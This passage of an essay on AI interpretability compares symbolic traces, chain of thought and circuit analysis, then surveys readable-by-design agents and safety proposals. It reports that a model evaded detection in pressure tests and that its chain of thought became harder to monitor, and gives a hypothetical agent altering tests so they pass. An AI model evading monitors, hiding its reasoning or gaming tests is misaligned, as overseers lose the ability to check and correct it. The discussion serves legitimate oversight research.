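For arithmetic, the readout comes close to a symbolic trace. With (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reaches the top of the lens readout first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 near the end.

These representations account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, but much of the deliberate reasoning seems to depend on them. When the researchers suppressed them heavily, accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step dropped to near zero, while performance on simple classification barely changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the written steps carry results the network would otherwise have to hold internally. This supports METR's view of the chain of thought as a scratchpad, and is some evidence that chains of thought in a commercial model contribute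 more to the answer than the swapped maze traces did.

A word can appear in the readout without causing what the model does. While the model reads a Spanish passage, the lens shows "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens doesn't capture the information that kept the model writing in Spanish. Every rule in a Soar trace has fired, but a reader using the lens has to run the swap to know whether a listed word affected the output.

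The lens also has a more limited vocabulary than Soar's working memory. It can only list single tokens, so an idea without a one-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. Nor does it show how the words are related. A Soar triple like (S1 ^flight-mode vertical) shows what is vertical, but a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a readout has to work out how they are connected. Some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens alongside other tools and do not consider it sufficient for monitoring a model.

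Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the lens, includes a small reproduction on an open model, which is a first step toward independent evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

Chain of thought has become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The system card, the technical report published with the model, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the card also states that monitorability was significantly lower across most output lengths.

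OpenAI measured how much incriminating information the chain of thought contained when Astra misbehaved. The standard tests showed a decrease, according to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. In separate tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, and Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its concern about evasion rests largely on those artificial conditions, that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

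In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The model may have behaved better, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from what Astra no longer writes down. The monitoring OpenAI describes for its internal use covers full records of the model's work as well as its chain of thought, so visible actions should still count. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

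The design of future models may matter more than Astra's own scores. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) concerns OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass their internal activity repeatedly through the same layers, so they can do more computation for each word they write. Several of the experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until no readable steps were left, though they did not think it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

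### Symbolic traces, chain of thought and circuits compared

Chain of thought has one clear advantage over the older systems. A language model trained on medical textbooks can explain why young children should not take tetracycline, which MYCIN could not do. But even if the explanation is medically correct, it may not be why the model gave the advice.

Neither chain of thought nor circuit analysis can prove much about how a model behaves in general. A correct chain of thought on one occasion doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct, and a circuit graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. The formal methods that work on neural networks, discussed earlier for small networks, don't depend on either. In the table, "circuit analysis" includes the Jacobian lens.

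| | Symbolic trace | Chain of thought | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | High for the rules that fired. Hidden numbers and absent conditions are the main gaps. | Varies with the model and task. The text can omit a decisive factor or, as in the swapped mazes, have no bearing on the problem. | Researchers can test it by changing the network's activity. Each account is partial, and a graph may misstate the steps. |
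| **Meaning** | Programmers choose the names. Rules and sensors pin down some of them. | Ordinary language, easy to read, with no guarantee that the words play their usual role in the computation. | Researchers choose the labels or read off single words, then test some of them with swaps. |
| **Rationale** | Missing unless someone has added it. | Often there, and sometimes correct, but it need not be what the model acted on. | Missing. A graph shows that Texas led to Austin, not why that is the right answer. |
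| **Usability** | Good for developers of small agents. Large agents need tools such as Debrief. | Anyone can start reading, though the text may run to dozens of pages. | Specialists only. Lindsey and colleagues found about a quarter of their graphs satisfying. |
| **Proof** | A model checker can cover every run of a small agent, if the translation is right. | None about the model. A separate program can check the steps or the answer in a formal task. | None. Experiments support a claim about particular prompts. |

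## Whether a readable system could have matched a neural one

How much understanding people lost when AI moved to neural networks depends on what the field could have used instead. Writers who discuss this loss make three different comparisons, often without making clear which one they mean.

| Comparison | Neural networks are compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The symbolic agents that people actually built | Plenty, but the two sides cannot do the same things |
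| Same-task | A readable system that does one task equally well | Measurements, mostly on narrow tasks |
| General | A symbolic system scaled up to general ability | Arguments, since nobody has built one |

For tasks that no symbolic agent ever performed, AI had no readable system to lose when it moved to neural networks. No Soar agent could translate a letter, for example, or explain why tetracycline harms children's teeth. The loss looks largest in the historical comparison, because people can read and verify the copilot's rules but not the weights of a large language model. That comparison is fair for a job like the copilot's, which a small team can still do with a modest set of rules. But even TacAir-Soar, which only had to fly simulated aircraft, needed a second program to make its decisions understandable.

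### Equal accuracy on tables of named facts

The same-task comparison avoids this problem by holding performance equal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urges designers to use readable models from the start for decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical treatment, instead of building opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. Rudin denies that readable models have to be much less accurate.

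Her case rests mainly on data in tables whose columns a person can understand, such as age or number of previous arrests. On such data, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones once someone has prepared the columns carefully. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

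COMPAS is a trade secret, but it is not a neural network, so the example shows only that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. The more important limit is that someone had already sorted the information about each defendant into a few named columns before any model processed it. Photographs and pages of text have no such columns, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin also gives an example from computer vision, but the argument is strongest where people have already described the problem in their own terms.

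A few results come from tasks that don't involve tables. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest for programs that play a difficult dungeon game, hand-written programs beat neural ones. Researchers have also used a computer to search for a program that predicts the next character in a text, and the program it found did about as well as the best neural models of its day. Both results are old for this field. They show that readable systems could sometimes match neural ones on a well-defined task, but not that they could have kept up as neural networks grew.

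When accuracy is equal, a readable model has a clear advantage. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients might have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Measuring the model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in the records did die less often. A doctor who could read the model would probably question the link between asthma and lower risk at once.

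### When a rule list is harder to follow than a network

Lipton also questions whether rules are inherently readable. One of his definitions of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every step of the model from input to prediction in a reasonable time. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable, but human patience limits how long that time can be. He argues that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent by this standard than a compact neural network.

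The tiny network that chose between takeoff and hovering, for example, needs only one multiplication, one subtraction and a comparison, so a person can calculate its answer by hand, while nobody could do that for TacAir-Soar in an afternoon.

Lipton points out that the size of a model can be very different from the amount of work behind one prediction. A balanced decision tree with about a million endpoints needs only 20 yes-or-no tests to reach any one of them, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Someone can read those 20 tests to learn why the tree gave a particular answer, but would have to consider all the endpoints to learn what it does in general. A symbolic trace is like the list of 20 tests, in that it can be short and clear even if nobody understands the agent as a whole.

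Lipton also describes decomposable models, in which each part has an intuitive explanation. A set of well-named rules may be decomposable but too large to simulate by hand. He warns that these explanations can mislead. In a simple model of flu risk, the number attached to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw only a positive number might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

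### What sparse transformers cost

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) directly measured how much performance neural networks lose when they are made readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. At each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many units.

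The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it to a set standard with every other part of the network frozen at its average activity. They did the same with an ordinary "dense" model, in which nearly all the weights are non-zero, that predicted code about equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

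One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
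3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model writes.

This is nearly as easy to follow as a production rule, though no programmer wrote it and the researchers had to work out what the signals meant.

Another circuit decided whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It marked every opening bracket and averaged those marks over all the preceding text, treating a high average as a sign of a list within a list. From reading the circuit, the researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because more text lowers the average. In a hypothetical example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. Tests confirmed that the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

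Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models reduce this trade-off, because a larger network with the same number of non-zero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret.

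Better engineering might make networks of this kind more efficient, but Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient as dense ones, or to reach the level of the leading models. They had difficulty keeping circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. The figure of 16 is also an uncertain guide to the gain in understanding, because it measures the size of circuits for simple tasks. The team fully interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still partly spread over units that also did other things.

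A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), gives some independent support. It examined single weights instead of whole circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Wentworth's argument that the difference is an illusion

These comparisons assume that a symbolic model is easier to understand than a neural network to begin with. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, rejects that assumption. His example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. His argument has three premises:

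1. Labels do no computational work. The same diagram and the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would have the same content.
2. To interpret a system is to connect what is inside it with things in the world. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds reliably to trees, and only to trees, has interpreted that neuron.
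3. This is equally hard for every kind of system. Someone who wants to know whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees has to ignore the label and investigate, just as with an unlabelled neuron.

If all three are true, a neural network is no less interpretable than a model built from logic or probability. Wentworth even suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody can mistake their unlabelled units for something they understand.

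The first premise, which is essentially McDermott's renaming test, is sound but limited. The other two are more doubtful and drew most of the objections in the LessWrong discussion of the post.

### What the critics replied

Premise two leaves out much of what people want from a readable system. In *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, Khripin argues that interpretability matters because it lets people see why a system might be wrong. A hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels works poorly, but anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that he would call this detector uninterpretable, because its output doesn't reliably indicate trees and anyone who treated it as a tree detector would be misled.

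Wentworth and Khripin are partly arguing about a word. Wentworth is asking what the symbols mean, while Khripin is asking what causes the output. The copilot's trace could still show what caused the output after its names had been scrambled.

Steven Byrnes largely agreed with the post but objected to premise three, arguing that a probabilistic model might need far fewer parts than a neural network for the same task. A model with five unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, though nobody will understand either model if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. He would have preferred a more modest title, along the lines of logical and probabilistic systems can be giant messes too. Another participant doubted that the probabilistic model would be much smaller, and thought this was possible only if people already understand the process very well, as in some physics experiments,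 or if the data are too noisy to support a more detailed model.

Another objection is that a Bayes net (a diagram like the one with the sprinkler, plus its probabilities) reaches its answers through a known inference procedure, while a neural network could be using almost any procedure. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a standard inference algorithm on a huge Bayes net, they would rightly count this as great progress, even if they couldn't read the Bayes net. A designer who uses a Bayes net knows the inference procedure from the start.

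The same is true of Soar, which has a fixed decision procedure. This is probably the best answer to premise three because it doesn't depend on any label.

Other participants thought the difference was whether a person had specified the meanings in advance. They thought neural networks were hard to read because the meanings of their units are learned. In a hand-built model, the value of "season" may come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on a valve, so someone who reads the code can check what each variable tracks. On this view, a neural network would be readable too if a person chose the meaning of every unit and set the weights to match.

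Wentworth accepted part of this. He wrote that, at any given size, the problem is much worse when a system generates its own structure than when people write it. But he thought a fair comparison had to allow learning on both sides, because nobody could hand-code a symbolic system that solved the problems neural networks solve. Sparse transformers also learn, and they had much smaller circuits than dense models trained on the same data to the same level of performance. Structure therefore makes some difference even when no person has supplied the meanings, contrary to the strictest reading of premise three.

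### A symbolic model of the whole world

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks where an AI would store an ordinary fact, such as that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote it into the source code, they would also have to cover tyres that aren't black, muddy tyres, and everything else in a complicated world. The code would become too long for anyone to understand. If they wrote a learning algorithm instead, the system would find out about tyres for itself. That algorithm could be short and clear without making the learned system readable, as was the case with GPT-3, an early large language model.

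One answer is that a learning system could at least store what it learns in a known format. People might not be able to read a billion concepts, but they would know where the beliefs and goals were and how one affected the other. Soar offers something like this, since its learned rules have the same form as hand-written ones. Knowing the format would be a real advantage over a neural network, but people would still be far from understanding what the system will do.

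Replying to Khripin, Nathan Helm-Burger imagined turning a neural network into a Bayes net with a billion nodes, each accurately described. He thought this would be easier to interpret than the original network, but still too complex to trust with humanity's most important decisions.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) goes further in defence of neural networks. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that matrix arithmetic is the easiest to understand of all the known ways to build general intelligence, and that the difficulty comes mostly from what the networks learn about, not from their structure. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 16-fold difference in circuit size, at least for simple tasks. The first can't yet be tested against a readable alternative, because none has reached the same general ability.

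Designers could try to push learning towards something more readable. According to *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a light push leaves the system about as messy as before and a strong one cripples it, though someone might find a useful setting in between. The essay's example is the extra computation that sparsity requires, and it predicts that a search through symbolic programs would do even worse.

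The most hopeful reply is that large symbolic models already exist. In *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, cites the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. Perhaps no one person understands the whole of any of these programs, but teams can build, repair and extend them. Xuan expects readable systems to be less capable in some areas, such as recognising fine visual patterns, but perhaps not in others, such as learning how furniture parts fit together.

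These programs show that a large program can be readable. However, people wrote them about subjects they already understood, such as optics, and Xuan acknowledges that automatic methods for writing programs are a long way from doing the same. Byrnes accepted that a small learned program for recognising handwritten characters could be readable. He doubted that a model of the whole world, perhaps a billion times more complicated, would be, and asked how anyone would put English labels on the hunches of a great physicist thinking about mathematics.

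I find Byrnes more convincing, though neither of them can cite a system as evidence. The closest evidence probably comes from Doorenbos's Soar agents, which each learned over 100,000 rules for a single narrow task. A system that also had to learn about tyres, grammar, physics and manners would need many more, and most of them would have no human-chosen names.

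## Designs that try to keep the reasoning readable

If a large learned model is hard to read in any format, designers can still have a neural network supply knowledge or skill while a component that people can follow makes or checks the decisions. Researchers have tried several such designs, which differ in what a person can read, what makes the decision, and where the system becomes hard to read again.

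### Rules written by a language model

People usually have to write a cognitive architecture's rules by hand, which takes time and expertise. If a language model writes them instead, the finished agent still runs on production rules and leaves the usual trace, and no neural network takes part in its decisions.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, tried this in Soar with water-jug puzzles. In a typical one, a person has a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug, neither with markings, and has to measure out exactly one litre by filling, emptying and pouring. Their system works in a loop:

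1. A language model receives the puzzle in English, with reference material on Soar and some example rules, and writes a set of rules.
2. Soar runs the rules.
3. A language model in the role of critic receives the rules, the trace and the number of decision cycles, and suggests improvements in English.
4. The first model rewrites the rules, and the best set so far joins its examples.

They tested the system on 100 puzzles. The last column below compares the average number of decision cycles on solved puzzles with the smallest number possible.

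| Who wrote the rules | Puzzles solved | Cycles relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 84% | 3,390 times |
| Either language model, without an example | 0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one example | 55% | 2,553 times |
| Qwen Max, with one example | 66% | 2,593 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the loop | 86% | 1.76 times |
| Qwen Max, in the loop | 91% | 1.98 times |

The gain in speed is less impressive than it looks because the hand-written rules were deliberately basic. Even so, they solved every easy and medium puzzle and every puzzle with three jugs. The loop did not solve all of these. The rules failed only on hard puzzles, where Soar reached a limit of 500,000 cycles. Yuan and colleagues also gave the loop these rules as its first example, so it began with a working program for this kind of puzzle.

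The critic mattered most. Without it, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the agents again needed almost 3,000 times the minimum number of cycles. A symbolic trace may therefore be useful even when no person reads it, though the critic also had other information.

People can check the resulting rules with pencil and paper. To measure two litres with jugs of four and nine litres, the loop's ninth version prefers to fill the smaller jug and discourages emptying the larger one. These are the contents of the two jugs after each move, smaller jug first, on the two obvious routes:

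```
Fill the smaller jug first:
4,0  0,4  4,4  0,8  4,8  3,9  3,0  0,3  4,3  0,7  4,7  2,9

Fill the larger jug first:
0,9  4,5  0,5  4,1  0,1  1,0  1,9  4,6  0,6  4,2
```

The first route takes 12 moves and the second takes 10. Yuan and colleagues also count the starting position as a cycle, which brings the totals to 13 and 11, and they report an average of 13 for the generated rules. The rules therefore seem to make Soar take the slower route. With jugs of three and five litres and a target of one litre, filling the smaller jug first is faster. A reader can work all this out because the preference is explicit, but the rule doesn't include a reason for it, and nobody can look up the reason in the language model's weights.

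In *NL2CA*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to drive through three simulated scenes in virtual reality, such as a motorway where another car cuts in, and then interviewed them about their decisions. A language model turned the interviews into rules for a Python version of ACT-R. In 50 test runs of each scene, agents with these rules succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time on average, against 65.3 per cent for agents with expert-designed rules. The experts' rules did better in one scene.

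In another version, the language model also filled in details that the drivers might have left out. This agent succeeded in only 12 per cent of the motorway runs, compared with 58.7 per cent for the agent built from the interviews alone. Deng and colleagues suspect that the added conditions made the rules too narrow. A reader may mistake such conditions for sensible caution, and would have to test the agent to find out that they do harm.

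The reasoning becomes opaque again when several rules match at once, because learned utilities then influence the choice, as in ACT-R. Here the rewards come from making the same decisions as the human drivers. The interviews are another weak point because they took place after the drive, when people tend to reconstruct their reasons, as Ericsson and Simon warned. The rules may accurately describe what drivers do without being the cause of it.

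The robot in Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, depends less on the language model. It is a simulated Soar robot that tidies a kitchen, stores groceries and organises an office. The language model suggests only goals, such as that a mug from the dish rack should end up in the cupboard with the door closed. Before acting on a suggestion, the robot checks three things:

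- It can parse the sentence.
- It can see every object that the sentence mentions.
- It can do what the goal requires.

If the language model suggests putting the dish rack itself in a cupboard, the robot replies that it can't grab the rack and asks again. The model then picks one of the goals that passed the robot's checks, and a person can accept or reject it. The robot plans how to reach the goal, and Soar learns rules from the planning, so the robot can repeat the task without the model.

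Without human help, this method completed 77 to 94 per cent of each task, compared with 35 to 66 per cent for an earlier method without the checks. With a person approving the goals, it completed every task in full, and the person needed 52 to 68 per cent fewer words than with the earlier method.

The language model's choice among the remaining goals is opaque because the model outputs only a number from a list, without a reason. The robot's three checks cover only what the robot can do, so a goal of storing a clean mug in the refrigerator would probably pass them all, and the person would have to reject it. But the opaque step happens before the robot has moved anything, and the selected goal is a short sentence that anyone can judge.

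### Reasoning that a solver carries out

A language model can also hand the reasoning over to a solver, a program that works out exactly what follows from a set of formulas or instructions. The model translates the question into logic or code, and the solver runs it to get the answer. Qing Lyu and colleagues described one version, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, in 2023. The approach also suits cognitive architectures. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024), Wray, Kirk and Laird had language models turn problem descriptions into semi-formal specifications that an existing reasoning system could use.

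Unlike an ordinary chain of thought, the translated text certainly causes the answer, because the solver has nothing else to work from. Anyone who changes a formula can run the solver again and see what difference it makes. The weak point is the translation. For example, a flight manual might contain the sentence "The copilot may take off only if the pilot has agreed." A careless translator could reverse it:

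```
Correct:   takeoff -> agreed
Reversed:  agreed  -> takeoff
```

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The solver reasons correctly from either formula, but the two give different answers when it is asked whether taking off without the pilot's agreement would break the rule. Under the correct formula it would, because the left side is true and the right side is false. The reversed formula requires nothing when the pilot has not agreed, so the solver finds no violation.

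Deng and colleagues measured how often such translations succeed. In their system, a small language model drafts a formula, larger ones criticise it, and another revises it. The final formula was right for 80.6 per cent of a small set of difficult sentences and 90.2 per cent of a sample from a larger, artificial set. The small model alone scored 97.5 per cent on the larger set, which resembled its training data, but 22.2 per cent on the difficult sentences. Criticism and revision therefore helped a lot with unfamiliar sentences, but may have introduced errors into some correct drafts of familiar ones. An error rate of one in five would be too high for a flight manual unless a person checked every formula.

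That check is practical for one sentence but less so for a thousand. A person who reads only the formulas cannot tell what the translator left out. Deng and colleagues discard any formula that contains "until" or "eventually", because a single if-then rule cannot express it. If a driver had said "I stayed behind the lorry until the next lane was clear", the remark would have had no effect on the agent. A Soar programmer could express that behaviour with several rules and an item in working memory.

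### Language agents with the layout of an architecture

In another group of designs, the language model makes the decisions, and only the structure around it comes from the older systems. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it memory and tools. Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework that gives such agents a working memory, long-term memories for experiences, facts and skills, and a cycle of proposing, evaluating and selecting actions. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) also recommends using older cognitive models and AI algorithms as templates, and notes that successful agents already use many of them.

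A copilot of this kind might keep the line "vertical flight, throttle 0.4, pilot has agreed" in its working memory. When the program prompts the model for options, it generates "take off" and "hover". When prompted for ratings, it rates takeoff 8 and hovering 5, and ordinary code selects the higher. The log of this decision looks like a Soar trace and accurately records these steps. But in Soar, a reader can look up the rule that ranked takeoff above hovering, whereas here a neural network produced the ratings. The program could prompt the model to explain them, but the resulting chain of thought may not reflect how the model produced them.

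In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined how much language agents have taken from the older designs. They compared ten families of cognitive architecture with eight general toolkits for building agents and 42 systems that focus on particular mechanisms, using a list closed on 26 July 2026. They rated each mechanism from D0, where the modern system shares only an idea or a label, to D4, where experience changes how the agent later uses the mechanism.

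Many mechanisms had carried over, but often separately. Some agents classify a failed action and choose a matching repair. Others can return to an earlier point and try a different branch, or change their behaviour after a failure. None of the reviewed systems had Soar's whole sequence from impasse to substate to learned rule.

This gap matters to readers as well as designers. A Soar impasse identifies what the agent lacked, such as a preference between two candidates. A language agent may instead write a paragraph about what went wrong, and that paragraph could be mistaken. Fan and Lan also warn that similar names can hide differences. For example, a saved checkpoint is equivalent to a substate only if a particular kind of failure creates a separate problem to solve.

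GraSP, one system in the review, comes closer to a readable plan. It turns a task into a graph of steps with explicit conditions before and after each one. It checks every step, and if one fails, it repairs that step or plans again. A person can see which step failed, though a language model still contributes to the plan.

Fan and Lan describe their ratings as provisional because only one person assigned them. The ratings do not measure readability. A D4 rating requires the agent to learn from its results, and this learning can make the agent harder to follow, as utilities do in ACT-R.

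The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the most ambitious claim for such agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Many worries about AI concern systems that learn a goal from rewards. The designer may reward the wrong thing, the system may learn a different goal from the one intended, and people may be unable to tell what it has learned by inspecting it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents reduce all three problems because people give them goals in plain language, which the model already understands well, and because the agents store their beliefs and plans as text that anyone can read or edit.

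How much an agent's stored text reveals about its reasoning depends on how much the agent relies on that text. Suppose an agent works on a task for a week, and its program clears the model's context every hour, keeping only a notebook in English. Anything the agent learned on Wednesday and needs on Thursday must be in the notebook, unless it left notes elsewhere. Someone can test whether a line matters by deleting it. Within any one hour, however, the model may reach a decision for reasons it never writes down.

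A more basic objection is that the agent may also have goals that aren't written down. Its language model has itself been trained, often with rewards, and may have picked up tendencies that don't appear in the notebook. An agent whose written goal is to fix a program might alter the tests so that they pass, because similar tricks earned rewards in training. The problem of learned goals would then have moved from the agent to the model inside it.

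*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) anticipated part of this objection, although it uses "language agents" to mean systems that act only by producing language. It predicts that people will find explanations in words easier to understand, but adds that such systems still need an incentive to give true and useful ones. It also says their inner workings will probably be about as hard to interpret as those of agents that act in the physical world. Plain-language plans are useful because people can inspect and edit them, but someone still has to test whether the agent follows them.

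### A cognitive model beside a neural agent

Researchers can run a cognitive model beside a neural agent to explain its decisions, without changing how the agent makes them. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Military Academy at West Point did this in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*. They used a small mission in the computer game StarCraft 2, in which the player sends a soldier to either an orange beacon or a green one, and the orange beacon is worth more.

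The soldier walks in a straight line to wherever the player clicks. If the green beacon is in the way, he touches it first, which ends the round with the lower reward, so a good player would send him around it. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning always clicked directly on the more valuable beacon. It might have had no way to go around the green beacon, or it might not have distinguished blocked paths from clear ones.

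To find out, they built an ACT-R model with examples of four situations: green only, orange only, both with a clear path, and both with a blocked path. Each example contained the action an expert would choose and the activity of 256 units in one layer of the network. During a new game, the model ignored the names of the situations, recalled the example whose 256 numbers were most similar to the network's current activity, and predicted that example's action. It then saved the new situation with the predicted action, so it could form combinations the expert had not supplied.

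If the layer had distinguished sharply between blocked and clear paths, the model would nearly always have recalled the matching kind of example. Instead, it mixed them up:

| Situation | Model predicts a click on orange | Model predicts going around |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 49.0% | 50.8% |
| Blocked path | 36.0% | 63.9% |

The model predicted 70 per cent of the network's actions overall and 36 per cent in blocked cases. Somers and colleagues conclude from the model's confusion that the network does not have the concept "blocking". In a plot of the layer's activity, the points for blocked and clear paths overlap completely, which supports their conclusion.

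The conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. The model predicted a detour 13 percentage points more often when the path was blocked, which suggests that the layer carried at least some information about the blockage. Somers and colleagues chose this layer partly because it did not depend on positions on the screen. It selects the type of action, while another part of the network selects where to click. Whether a path is blocked depends on position, so information about it might be in that other part.

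With this method, people can read an ACT-R trace in an expert's own terms, but the network still makes every decision. Like VISTA, the model explains the agent from outside, but it has access to some of the agent's internal activity. It can also show that a human concept is missing, which the network's own log would not show. It can only describe the network with names people have supplied, so if the network relied on a pattern no expert had thought of, the model would have to assign it to an existing category.

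### Proposals for more advanced AI

Three proposals extend these ideas to AI systems that may be too capable for people to supervise directly.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed cognitive emulation in 2023. They want to build AI out of steps that resemble human reasoning, so that people can follow how it reaches a result and predict what it can and cannot do. Some steps may still use a neural network, but the designers would keep these few and limited. A reader could then follow how the parts fit together, though the neural steps themselves would remain opaque. The 2023 post describes an aim and reports no experiments, and Conjecture's December 2024 roadmap was also a plan for future systems.

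The most serious difficulty with cognitive emulation is that people cannot state much of their expertise as steps. MYCIN's physicians often could not explain the rules they followed. A system built only from explicit steps might therefore perform worse than the expert it imitates. If the designers fill the gaps with neural networks, the difficult judgements will occur in the opaque parts of the system.

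*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a proven limit on the risk that it doesn't. For the copilot, a neural network might propose a flight path, and the verifier would let the aircraft follow it only after proving that it stays clear of buildings under the model's assumptions about wind and engine power. People could read those assumptions and check the proof by machine without having to follow the network's reasoning.

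The proposal has substantial funding but few demonstrated results for general AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools. Verification already works for small systems such as the copilot's rules, but a general AI would need a model of everything its actions might affect, including people. As with the copilot, the proof would be only as reliable as the model. If engineers write that model by hand, it will leave things out, and if a computer learns it, people may be unable to read it.

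In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that does not act. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. People would make the decisions. The system could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is above a limit. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

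A person could read the theories and the probabilities, but a neural network would have to do much of the work of finding the theories and calculating the answers. If the guardrail reports a one in 10,000 chance of harm, the reader cannot tell from that number whether the network has overlooked a theory under which harm is likely. Someone could also easily turn the system into an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and asking again. Bengio's design would then supply the intelligence for the kind of system he wants to avoid, so its safety depends on how people use it as well as on how it works.
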